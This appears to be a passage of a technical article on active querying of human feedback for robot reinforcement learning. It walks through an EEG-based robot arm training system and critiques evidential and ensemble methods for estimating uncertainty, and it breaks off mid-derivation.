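# Active Querying of Human Feedback in Robot Reinforcement Learning: When to Ask, and How to Guard Against Noise and Forgetting

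## What the robot learns from, and why each question has a cost

Active querying of human feedback is a family of methods for training robots in which the learning program decides when to ask a person for a judgement. The robot practises a task by trial and error and occasionally asks whether a move was good or which of two attempts looked better. Each request is a query, and the number of queries, or minutes of human time, that a training run can use is its query budget, which is usually small. Some of the answers are wrong, and a neural network that trains on new answers can lose what it learned from old ones, so a method that asks good questions can still waste the person's time if it handles the answers badly.

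### The arm and the obstacle

In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to carry a block to a fixed spot with an obstacle in the way. Participants gave their judgements through a brain-computer interface (BCI), in this case an EEG headset. The task is simple enough to describe completely, yet it involves most of the subject's difficulties.

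The arm's state at any moment consists of nine numbers, three for the position of its hand and six for distances that laser sensors measure along the three axes. It has six possible actions, a short step of fixed length in either direction along each axis. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state. After each action the environment returns a number called the reward, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a whole attempt, or episode.

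The arm receives −0.05 for every ordinary step, +10 for reaching the goal and −5 for a collision. An episode ends at the goal, at a collision or after 80 steps. Researchers call such a reward sparse because nearly every step returns the same number and the arm earns the +10 only after a long sequence of correct steps. The shortest route takes 33 to 41 steps, depending on where the arm starts.

An untrained arm moves more or less at random, and random moves mostly cancel each other. After 80 moves, the hand is typically only about nine steps (the square root of 80) from where it began, if it has hit nothing. The arm therefore almost never earns the +10. Instead, it receives a total of −4 when time runs out and −5 or worse when it crashes. It can learn from these penalties to avoid the obstacle, but they give it no information about what lies beyond. Most runs that used only the sparse reward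 struggled to learn the task.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) isolates the same problem in a toy task. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows. A standard learner could solve the task with at most 13 bits, and the researchers argue that better exploration techniques would not help because the space is too large to explore.

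Wang and colleagues tried a dense reward that penalized the robot in proportion to its distance from the goal. It worked well for a wheeled robot in an easier navigation task, but on the arm every run failed, which was worse than with the sparse reward. The arm greedily reduced its distance to the goal and could not get over the obstacle. Writing a good dense reward takes expertise and a lot of trial and error, which is the usual argument for bringing in a person.

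The argument is incomplete because one remedy needs no human input. Andrychowicz and colleagues store each failed attempt a second time, as though the place where it ended had been the goal. This let their learner solve the bit problem with up to 50 bits. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with this one, so their results don't show how much human effort the obstacle task needed.

### What the person does

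To give evaluative feedback, a person watches the robot and presses a button to judge an action good or bad. This is attractive because people can judge performances they could never give, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. A coach, for example, can correct an athlete who is better than the coach ever was. But evaluative feedback requires steady attention and quick reactions, and a robot that takes several actions per second moves too fast for anyone to label a single action.

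In a preference comparison, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. Clips of one or two seconds were enough in the best-known version of the method, which Zhang and colleagues describe. The answers train a reward model, a network that learns to score preferred clips higher, and ordinary reinforcement learning then uses those scores as its reward. People may need to give feedback on as little as 1% of the robot's actions, though this figure somewhat understates their effort, since comparing two clips takes longer than pressing a button. Each answer also provides little information. It does not identify when a clip went wrong, and comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, not their absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey concerned mainly with language models.

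Interventions require the most from the person, who takes over control of the robot to correct it and so must be able to do the task, or at least the difficult part of it. In the *UniIntervene++* (2026) experiments, people did this on a real industrial arm using a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for steering in three dimensions. An intervention is very informative because it gives the program an alternative action in exactly the kind of state where the policy was failing.

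A robot can need a lot of human help while it learns. On a real-robot insertion task in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the intervention rate after half an hour of training was 32.5% for the full method and 45% for a version without one of its components. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats this labour as the main obstacle to wider use, and reports 57% fewer human interventions when a second model detects unproductive exploration and handles most of the recovery.

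Human corrections can also be flawed. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The supervisors tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while and hardly reacted to single bad moves. Measured against a well-trained reference policy, their corrective actions were also worse than the actions people take when demonstrating a task from the start. A learner that copies every intervention as if it came from an expert will copy some poor behaviour.

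### What does "good" mean?

The program receives a button press as a number, and its designers must assume something about what that number measures. Most work on evaluative feedback makes one of two assumptions.

The older approach is TAMER (training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Reinforcement learning is hard because a reward can arrive late, and the learner then has to work out which of many earlier actions earned it. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive person has already done this work. Someone who sees the arm rise in front of the obstacle approves because they can see where the move leads. TAMER therefore treats the person's judgement as a direct label on the recent state and action. It fits a model that predicts this judgement for each action, then takes the action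 with the highest prediction, without adding up future rewards.

TAMER treats a judgement as an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and behaving as the trainer wishes from then on. The model doesn't change when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied. To allow for reaction time, the program can spread the credit from one press over several recent actions. For a simulated car that acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone spread it over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press.

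Nine people trained TAMER programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. Methods that search for a policy without human help reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but showed no learning in their first 500 games. Human feedback made early learning faster but led to much lower final scores. Knox and Stone concluded much the same and proposed relying on people early in training and on the environment's own reward for fine-tuning.

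MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) dispute the theory behind TAMER in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They had people train a virtual dog and compared their ratings of the same mediocre step. On a scale from −50 to 50, the step averaged +9.8 from people who had previously watched the dog behave badly and −18.3 from people who had watched it behave just as mediocrely. This suggests that trainers compare an action with what the learner usually does.

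Their algorithm COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) accordingly reads a judgement as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s), the value of the state, is the total reward expected from it under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in that state and then following the current policy. Suppose that just short of the obstacle a step upward is worth 6, a step sideways 4 and a step straight ahead 1. While the arm nearly always goes straight ahead, V is close to 1, and a sideways step has an advantage of about +3. Once the arm nearly always goes up, V is close to 6, and the sideways step has an advantage of about −2. Under TAMER, the step should get the same judgement both times. COACH uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly, making the action more likely in that state if the feedback is positive and less likely if it is negative.

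This disagreement affects whether a robot can reuse old answers for training. If TAMER is right, a judgement from the first minute still holds in the thirtieth, but if COACH is right, it applied only to the policy the robot was following at the time, which has since changed.

### Choosing what to ask

Wang and colleagues divide the arm's workspace into a grid of 21 × 21 × 11 positions, with six possible actions at each. A person could judge about 29,000 moves, but the budget was at most 1,000 answers. The program can ask only some 3% of the possible questions, so its choice of questions matters a good deal.

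Active learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with this choice, lets the learner pick which examples to have labelled. In the pool-based form, the learner selects the most useful examples from an unlabelled stock, as a robot does when it searches its recorded attempts for two clips to compare. In the stream-based form, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to ask about each one. The arm works this way, requesting a judgement only when its confidence in a move falls below a threshold. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, add that a learner may also construct its own examples. A robot learning to pour can move its hand to a new position and ask whether pouring could start there.

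Most of the theory was developed for classifiers, programs that sort things such as photographs into categories, and it fits robots poorly. A classifier can request a label for any photograph in the pool at any time, but the arm can ask only about states it reaches, which depend on its own policy. An arm that always crashes into the obstacle cannot ask about the space behind it. After each crash it starts again and crosses the same familiar stretch, so if it asks at every step, it uses most of its query budget on moves it has already mastered.

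This problem appeared early in imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's demonstrations. A policy trained only on states the expert visited makes a small error, reaches a state the expert never visited, and then makes a larger error. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard fix, an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects the expert's actions for the states the learner visits and retrains the policy on all the data gathered so far.

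Cakmak and Thomaz also stress that a robot must be physically able to carry out its query safely, and that the query takes up both the robot's time and the person's. They cite earlier user studies in which people disliked working with a robot that asked constantly. Queries slow down even a simulated arm, which can practise at high speed until it needs feedback but must then move slowly enough for a person to follow.

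### Doubt, noise and forgetting

A robot can be unsure for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If a robot arm has never been above an obstacle, it cannot predict what a person would say about a move there, but a few answers would be enough for it to learn. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the answers themselves. If the routes to the left and right of the obstacle are equally good, a person may approve of the left one today and the right one tomorrow, and collecting more answers will not remove the inconsistency. A robot that asks whenever it is unsure, without distinguishing the two, may use up its limited queries on questions that have no stable answer.

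The noise rate is the share of feedback labels that are wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulated tests, a program stood in for the person and answered correctly 70% of the time, a noise rate of 30%. Of the 300 answers the arm received, about 90 would have been wrong.

Replay means storing past data and training on it repeatedly. Suppose the arm clears the obstacle once, by luck. If the program discards that episode after a single update, the network learns little from it. Keeping the episode in an experience buffer, which stores the robot's own past data, lets the network train on it hundreds of times. A feedback buffer does the same for human answers, storing each one with the state and action it concerns. It also stores false answers, so the network can train on those just as often.

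Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. The same weights produce the network's output in every state, so adjusting them for one state can worsen the output in another. MacGlashan and colleagues saw something similar when they used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. After training on the cylinder, the robot had lost part of its behaviour towards the ball and drifted off course on the way back. They attribute this to how TAMER interprets feedback, and the trainer was one of the researchers, so the episode is a better example of what forgetting looks like than of what causes it.

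These difficulties make one another worse. An arm that asks only where it is unsure will gather its answers around the obstacle, where a person may also find it hard to tell a good move from a bad one. The feedback buffer then fills with hard and possibly noisy cases and holds few examples of the easy approach, so the network can forget that part of the task.

A learner that decides when to ask and guards against noise and forgetting runs in a loop. After the arm acts, the program estimates how uncertain it is about the move, and either lets the arm continue at full speed or stops to ask. It stores the answer with the state and action, filters out answers that look wrong, and trains the network on a mixture of new and old data. Then it checks whether the arm has improved and can still do what it could before. The next attempt starts from a slightly different policy, so the arm reaches different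 states and the program can ask different questions.

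## One complete system, from brain signals to a trained robot arm

The system Wang and colleagues used to train the arm in 2020 contains every part of this loop and works in three stages. First, a classifier learns to read a person's judgement from an EEG recording. The person then watches the arm practise, and the program uses the judgements to train a feedback policy, a rough rule for choosing moves. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a second policy on the sparse reward, with the feedback policy choosing the moves at the start.

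The same group had built a simpler version a year earlier. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive past obstacles to a fixed goal. The robot could step forward, turn left or turn right, and it asked for feedback on every action. The researchers recorded brain signals at a pace of one action every 1.5 seconds, so a budget of 1,000 answers lasted the whole 25-minute session. That was enough for the robot to learn a route of 17 to 19 steps from nearly the same starting point each time. The arm's route is twice as long, with six possible actions at each step. Akinola and colleagues had already named active learning as a way to learn more from a limited number of answers.

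### Reading a judgement from an EEG

When a person sees a robot make a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response, called an error-related potential, in less than a second. The response is involuntary, so the person only has to watch and pay attention. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, note that relatively few studies have used it to reduce a machine's future mistakes rather than correct the current one.

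The program needs a calibration session with each person before it can detect the response. The person watches the simulated arm move at random while 64 electrodes record 2,048 samples per second. The program takes the first 0.8 seconds of EEG after each move, corrects for the signal level just before the move, and keeps only frequencies between 1 and 30 Hz. It labels each move good or bad using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. After about 600 moves, the researchers train a small neural network to tell recordings that followed good moves from those that followed bad ones.

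The classifier was right on 55% to 73% of test moves, depending on the person, so the noise rate was between 27% and 45%. Chance accuracy is 50%. Brain signals can be decoded more accurately in other settings. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) reached a balanced accuracy of 91% with a simulated robot that learned which action went with which human gesture. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on errors and on correct actions. But Akinola and colleagues cite earlier work in which the response to watching a robot's errors was harder to decode than other error signals.

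The calibration takes 20 minutes and about 600 judged moves, none of which count towards the query budget. It relies on a program that can give the right move everywhere, which could itself train the arm without human help. This is reasonable in an experiment, where the researchers need correct answers to compare with. When nobody can write such a program, Wang and colleagues propose that an expert or the participant label the calibration moves, which would add to the human effort. Akinola and colleagues suggest calibrating on an easier task, such as driving in a smaller room.

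### How the program measures its doubt

The feedback policy is a network with a single hidden layer of 32 units and about 700 adjustable weights. The researchers kept it small because it has to learn from at most 1,000 unreliable answers. They assume that the person has a best policy in mind and approves of a move if it agrees with that policy. As in TAMER, a judgement then depends only on the state and the action, so the program can keep using old answers.

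An ordinary classifier would output one probability that a move is good. A value of 0.5 could mean that the answers conflict or that there have been no answers at all. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues use evidential deep learning, a method that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, developed for image classifiers. For each of the six actions, the network outputs two numbers that are zero or larger, the evidence that the action is good and the evidence that it is bad. Three formulas turn them into a prediction and a confidence:

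α = evidence + 1 (once for good, once for bad)

probability good = α_good / (α_good + α_bad)

confidence = total evidence / (total evidence + 2)

The two α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which here is a curve over the possible probabilities that the move is good. With no evidence, both values are 1 and the curve is flat, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. As evidence accumulates, the curve narrows around one value. Sensoy and colleagues define uncertainty as the number of categories divided by the sum of the α values, and the confidence used here is one minus this uncertainty.

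The policy picks the action with the highest probability of being good, and the program compares the confidence for that action with a threshold. Suppose the best move on the open stretch before the obstacle has evidence of 3 for good and 1 for bad. The α values are 4 and 2, so the probability is 4/6, or 0.67, and the confidence is also 4/6. With a threshold of 0.4, the arm continues at full speed. Closer to the obstacle, the evidence for the best move is only 0.6 for good and 0.2 for bad. The probability is still 0.57, but the confidence drops to 0.8/2.8, or 0.29, so the program slows the arm and takes its next answer from the person's EEG.

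Now suppose the evidence is 5 for good and 5 for bad. The probability is 0.5, so the program can't tell whether the move is good. Yet the confidence is 10/12, or 0.83, so the robot does not ask. This happens because the formula adds up the evidence on both sides, which measures how much evidence there is but not whether the two sides agree. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls this kind of prediction "balanced and certain".

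If the two routes round the obstacle really are equally good, the robot is right to stop asking, because more answers would settle nothing. With a noisy teacher, though, a tie is often due to chance. If the robot simply counted answers, ten answers from someone who is right 60% of the time would split five to five in one case out of five. The robot would then stop asking, even though the question has a correct answer that a few dozen more judgements would probably reveal.

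Wang and colleagues describe the rule as asking about moves that the policy is not sure are good. The formula is slightly different because it also counts certainty that a move is bad as confidence, so evidence of 0 for good and 10 for bad also gives 0.83. The policy would choose such a move only if the other five looked even worse, and a person's answer would be especially useful then.

The loss used to train the network raises a further difficulty. It has two parts. The first, an expected cross-entropy, is large when the distribution gives little weight to the person's answer. The second measures the distribution's distance from the flat distribution, which discourages evidence, and its coefficient λ rises from 0 to 1 over training. Sensoy and colleagues had tried the same cross-entropy but preferred a squared error because the cross-entropy made the network far too confident. They also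 applied the second part only to evidence for the wrong answer, whereas Wang and colleagues' formula, as printed, applies it to all evidence.

For repeated answers about a single move, the printed loss is therefore lowest when the total evidence equals 1/λ, however many answers there are. Confidence would be 0.83 at λ = 0.1, 0.5 at λ = 0.5, and 0.33 at λ = 1. At λ = 1, a network that fitted the loss perfectly would end up below the 0.4 threshold everywhere, and the arm would ask about every move. Wang and colleagues report that it asked mainly near the obstacle, so either training stopped well short of this point or their code differed from the formula. Either way, the confidence does not measure how much the program has seen. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that such measures are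 relative rather than absolute, and *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) treats the method as a useful heuristic.

Wang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a confidence level with each prediction. It was much slower than the network and fitted the false answers too closely.

### Sorting the answers

Every answer, true or false, goes into the feedback buffer and stays there.

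An answer in the first store also enters the second, the purified buffer, if the network's current prediction for that state and action matches the answer and its confidence is above a second threshold. Suppose the classifier reported that an upward step in front of the obstacle was good, and after some training the network's evidence for that step is 2.5 for good and 0.8 for bad. The network predicts "good" with a confidence of 3.3/5.3, or 0.62, so the answer qualifies at a threshold of 0.6. If the classifier had misread the EEG and reported "bad", the answer would stay only in the feedback buffer.

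This works because true answers still outnumber false ones, so a trained network should fit the true ones better. Because each training step draws on both buffers, the network trains on a purified answer more often than a suspect one.

No answer can enter the purified buffer when it arrives, because the program asks only when its confidence is below the asking threshold, and the purifying threshold is higher. The network must first become more confident about the move by training on that answer or on answers about similar moves. The published algorithm rebuilds the purified buffer at every query, so an answer can drop out again if the network changes its prediction.

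The weakness of the confidence formula also affects the purified buffer. With evidence of 5.2 for good and 4.8 for bad, the network gives "good" a probability of only 0.52, but its confidence is still 0.83. The buffer therefore accepts every "good" answer about that move and rejects every "bad" one. Further training then pushes the network towards "good", which can turn a near tie into a firm prediction without any new information from the person.

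The 2019 system had a single feedback buffer, which gave more weight to recent answers. This helps a network adapt to recent feedback but does little to preserve what it learned early on. Wang and colleagues say the purified buffer also reduces catastrophic forgetting, because the network keeps training on important old answers.

### Handing over to reinforcement learning

The feedback policy seldom finishes the task, but it reaches the goal more often than random moves would, and even a few successes help reinforcement learning greatly. The feedback policy chooses every move for the first 20% of the last stage, and then the policy under training takes over. The 2019 system made this change gradually. At the start of each episode, the feedback policy had a chance of being put in charge, and this chance fell steadily from 80% to zero by halfway through training.

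Wang and colleagues train the new policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that learns from moves the current policy has just made. PPO isn't designed to learn from another policy's attempts, so the successes from the first 20% would largely be wasted. The researchers therefore added imitation and two more buffers.

The episode buffer holds the steps of the current attempt, because the program can't calculate how much reward followed a move until the attempt is over. The program then adds up the rewards from each step onwards to get that step's total, R, and moves the steps with their totals to the experience buffer. Finally, it empties the episode buffer for the next attempt.

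The experience buffer keeps past attempts by both policies, good and bad, but the new policy imitates only the good parts. For a stored action a in state s, the imitation loss is

−log π(a|s) × (R − V(s)), if R is greater than V(s), and otherwise 0

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the action, and V(s) is its current estimate of the state's value. Reducing the loss makes the action more likely, with a larger effect the more R exceeds V(s). When R is higher, a second term also raises the estimate towards it. The idea comes from *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), which found that reproducing past successes helps a great deal on tasks where exploration is hard, and on various others.

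Suppose V at the arm's starting point is about −4 because nearly every attempt has run out of time. The feedback policy then reaches the goal in 60 moves. Ignoring the discount that the program applies to later rewards, R is about 7, far above V, so the new policy is trained strongly to copy the attempt. Much later, the new policy can reach the goal in 40 moves, and V has risen to about 8. The 60-move attempt is still in the buffer, but its R is now below V, so it has no effect. This filter lets the new policy learn from an inefficient feedback policy and then outperform it.

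### Results with a simulated teacher

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests with a simulated teacher, a program that gave correct feedback 60% or 70% of the time. They scored policies by success weighted by path length. A failed attempt scores 0, a successful one along the shortest route scores 1, and a successful one that takes twice that distance scores 0.5. Each result is an average over 10 runs.

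The full system solved the robot arm's task in most runs. Policies trained without feedback used the same imitation method and still struggled, so imitation alone does not explain the success. On the easier driving task, the full system also ended with a better policy than the 2019 version, but the two differ in the queries, the purified buffer and the imitation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

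The researchers measured each part's effect by removing one part at a time on the arm's task. They set the two thresholds by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. They list two values for each threshold, presumably one for each teacher.

| | Teacher right 60% of the time | Teacher right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used | 1,000 | 300 |
| Threshold for asking | 0.4 | 0.5 |
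| Threshold for the purified buffer | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Drop in the feedback policy's score without active queries | 55% | 43% |
| Drop in the feedback policy's score without the purified buffer | 23% | 40% |
| Correct answers in the purified buffer | 80% | 88% |

The more accurate teacher needed far fewer answers. On the driving task, it needed 450 instead of 1,000. Information theory roughly explains why. A yes-or-no answer that is right 60% of the time carries at most 0.03 bits of information, and one that is right 70% of the time carries at most 0.12. The 1,000 less accurate answers and the 300 more accurate ones therefore carry similar amounts of information, about 29 and 36 bits. A somewhat better classifier would have saved the person more time than any method in the table.

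Active queries made the larger difference, especially with the worse teacher. Without them, 1,000 answers from that teacher produced a final policy hardly better than one trained on the sparse reward alone. Part of the reason is that answers were wasted on the familiar stretch before the obstacle. Four in ten of this teacher's answers are false, and Wang and colleagues add that a run of false answers on that stretch can spoil behaviour the network had already learned.

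The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of choosing when to ask. Both versions received the same number of answers, but the version that asked at every step used 300 of them in 300 moves, which is fewer than four full-length attempts. The selective version also moved without asking, so it made more attempts and reached a wider range of states. A version that asked at random moments would have had the same advantage, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. They also did not measure how many answers the always-asking version would have needed to catch up, so the saving in answers is inferred from the selective version's better policy after the same number of answers.

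The purified buffer helped more with the better teacher, which is surprising because it was meant to deal with noise. The cause is hard to identify because the two columns also differ in the number of answers and probably in the thresholds. The purified buffer did hold more accurate answers than the feedback buffer. With the worse teacher, one in five of its answers was false, compared with two in five in the feedback buffer. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many answers it held or where in the workspace they came from. If most came from the open stretch, the buffer could be highly accurate and still teach the arm little about the obstacle.

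No experiment measured forgetting. A direct test would check whether the feedback policy could still manage the approach after training on answers about the obstacle. Removing the purified buffer removes both the filter against false answers and the extra review of old ones, so the drops of 23% and 40% could come from losing either.

The simulated teacher was also easier for the system to learn from than a real person might be. Its reliability was constant throughout the task, while a person may be least reliable near the obstacle, where the system requests feedback most often. It could also provide unlimited answers, which makes a grid search possible. Each combination of thresholds needs its own training run with its own answers, and no participant could sit through dozens of runs.

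### Six people and a simulated arm

Six people then took the teacher's place. Each spent 5 minutes getting used to the task, 20 one-minute sessions on calibration, and 30 one-minute sessions watching the simulated arm and giving feedback. The total of 55 minutes is the same as in the 2019 experiment, but the newer method achieved more in that time, on a harder task.

For four of the six people, the feedback was good enough to guide reinforcement learning to a successful policy. One of these four had very noisy signals and a correspondingly weak feedback policy, but the final policy still reached the best possible performance. For the other two, the classifier was right about 51% of the time, so their answers were useless. Active queries and purified buffers can't help there, because barely more than half of the answers are correct.

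The 2019 experiment had a similar outcome, working for five of seven people, whose classifiers were 60% to 67% accurate, and failing for the other two, at 56% and 57%. Wang and colleagues report a range of 55% to 73% for their participants, which must leave out the two at 51%. If the range describes the four successes, the newer system worked with a classifier at 55%, slightly less accurate than the two with which the older system failed. That would be encouraging, but a five-minute accuracy test at one move every 1.5 seconds covers only 200 moves, so each of these percentages is uncertain by three or four points.

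The human trial shows that the complete system can work with real brain signals, but it was not repeated without active queries or without the purified buffer, so the evidence for each part comes from experiments with the simulated teacher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for people whose signals a classifier can't read, and suggest using it with other kinds of feedback that vary less from person to person.

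Two more recent studies of EEG feedback for robot arms do not query the person. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, turned the classifier's estimated probability of an error into a continuous reward for a simulated arm that had to move a can past four obstacles, and reported results close to those of a carefully designed dense reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, added a similar reward at every step and varied its weight. Both studies used existing recordings of twelve people watching a robot, so the feedback was not a response to the simulated arm's own moves. In the second study, the success rate rose from 22% without the feedback to 37% at a weight of 0.3, but the spread between runs was larger than this increase. At a weight of 0.5, the success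 rate fell to 14%, which Kim, Shin and Jang attribute to noise in the signal.

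## Estimating what the robot does not know

To decide when to ask for feedback, a program needs a measure of the robot's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues used an evidential network, which adds up the evidence regardless of whether it conflicts. Their arm therefore treats a move with five points of evidence on each side as settled. Other methods avoid this fault but need more computing, more stored data or more labels from a person.

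### Separating missing knowledge from noise

Suppose the program trains several networks, instead of one, to predict whether the person will approve of a move. Such a group is an ensemble. Each of its K members gives a probability p_k that the answer will be "good", and the ensemble's prediction is the average, p̄. Entropy expresses the doubt in a yes-or-no prediction in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

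It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The entropy of the average prediction, H(p̄), is the total predictive entropy. Because p̄ is an average over the members, this total splits into two parts, where y stands for either possible answer:

H(p̄) = −(1/K) Σ_k Σ_y p_k(y) log₂ p̄(y)

= (1/K) Σ_k Σ_y p_k(y) log₂ [p_k(y) / p̄(y)] + (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)

The term on the right is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual members' predictions. It would remain even if we knew which member was correct, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The term before it is the mutual information, which is zero when all members make the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge. It equals how much the person's answer would reveal, on average, about which member is correct, so it measures epistemic uncertainty and is a natural way to value a query.

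Suppose the arm can ask about one of two moves. For move A, every member predicts 0.5. For move B, half the members predict 0.05 and the other half 0.95.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

An answer about move A would teach the program nothing, because every member of the ensemble gives either answer a 50% chance, while an answer about move B would contradict half of the members. Plain entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two moves.

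Plain entropy is nevertheless close to the textbook rule, uncertainty sampling, in which a learner asks about whatever it is least sure how to label. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses this rule for a robot that is unsure which logical formula describes its task, for example whether it must place a plate before a bowl. The rule does little harm there because each formula either accepts or rejects a performance, so if the teacher makes no mistakes, the expected entropy is zero and all the doubt is epistemic. Feedback from button presses and brain signals is much noisier.

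Noise also limits how large the mutual information can get. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, a well-trained ensemble member's predictions should stay between 0.3 and 0.7. An ensemble split evenly between those two values has a mutual information of only 0.12 bits, which is also the most that one answer from this teacher can convey. A robot that asks only when the mutual information exceeds 0.3 bits might work well with a careful teacher but would rarely ask this one.

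Jürgens and colleagues note that Wimmer and colleagues questioned in 2023 whether total uncertainty is a sum of these two parts. One difficulty is that if all members of an ensemble happen to start at 0.5, the mutual information is zero even though the ensemble has not been trained on any data. The measure works only if the members' predictions differ wherever data are missing.

### Getting networks to disagree

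Designers usually make the members differ by starting each one from different random weights. They can also give each member its own random sample of the answers, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose a person has judged a move good five times and bad five times, and each member simply learns the share of "good" in its own resample of those ten answers. The shares will vary, and the mutual information will be about 0.08 bits. After a thousand evenly split answers, it will be below 0.001 bits. Unlike Wang and colleagues' confidence formula, this ensemble can distinguish a tie that may be due to chance from a lasting one.

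The same idea works for other predictions. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the robot trains several reward models and asks the person to compare two movements when the models disagree. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method that asks for help when several estimates of a state's value disagree. The paper's own method uses the variance of the total reward that the robot expects. This variance relates directly to success, but it can also come from chance in the task, so a high value doesn't always mean that the robot lacks data.

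An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network. That hardly matters for a feedback policy with 700 weights, but with a large pretrained policy, even a second member adds a lot of computation.

Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute to train than an ensemble because it needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random set of the network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. For each decision, the program runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, with different units off each time, and treats the results as if they came from an ensemble.

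Both methods can fail when the networks make similar predictions about places the robot has never been. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) cites several studies in which ensemble members converged to similar functions. Suppose five networks have learned from answers about the open stretch before the obstacle, where moving forward is good. They may all predict 0.9 for moving forward behind the obstacle too, where the arm has never been. The mutual information is then zero and the total entropy only 0.47 bits, so the robot continues without asking.

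### Measuring distance from the data

A Gaussian process takes a more direct approach and measures how far a new state lies from the states in the data. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two states. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the states and ℓ is a length that the designer sets. For a single stored example, the uncertainty at a new state is

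u = 1 − k² / (1 + λ)

where λ is a small allowance for noise. With λ = 0.01, the uncertainty is about 0.01 at the stored state itself, 0.64 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at twice that distance. With many examples, the calculation also accounts for overlap between them, so ten nearly identical examples count for less than ten scattered ones.

The uncertainty in this formula depends only on where the program has data, not on what the person answered. Contradictory answers therefore don't affect it, and neither does agreement between networks that all make the same wrong prediction. The drawback is that the program can't use it to detect conflicting answers in a familiar state. The exact calculation also becomes slow with large datasets, because the work grows with the cube of the number of examples.

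Distances are useful only if they reflect differences that matter for the task. Two camera images can differ in thousands of pixels yet show the same situation. Researchers often measure distance between embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers a network uses internally to represent its inputs. *Active Learning based on Data Uncertainty and Model Sensitivity* (Chen, Klushyn and colleagues, 2018) did this for a robot arm that learned reaching movements from demonstrations. Its score rises where data are missing or where the planned movement would change abruptly, and the robot asks for a demonstration if the score along its path exceeds the average by more than one standard deviation. When the researchers made the arm carry out an uncertain movement anyway, it hit the obstacles, but it avoided them after further demonstrations.

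### What an evidential network measures

Evidential networks became popular because they were meant to estimate both kinds of uncertainty by running one network once. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that these networks don't provide either kind.

Their main result concerns what the training loss rewards. For a wide class of these methods, a network that minimizes the loss perfectly must match a fixed target. For a yes-or-no answer with a true probability p of "good", the target is

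α_good = 1 + p/λ and α_bad = 1 + (1 − p)/λ

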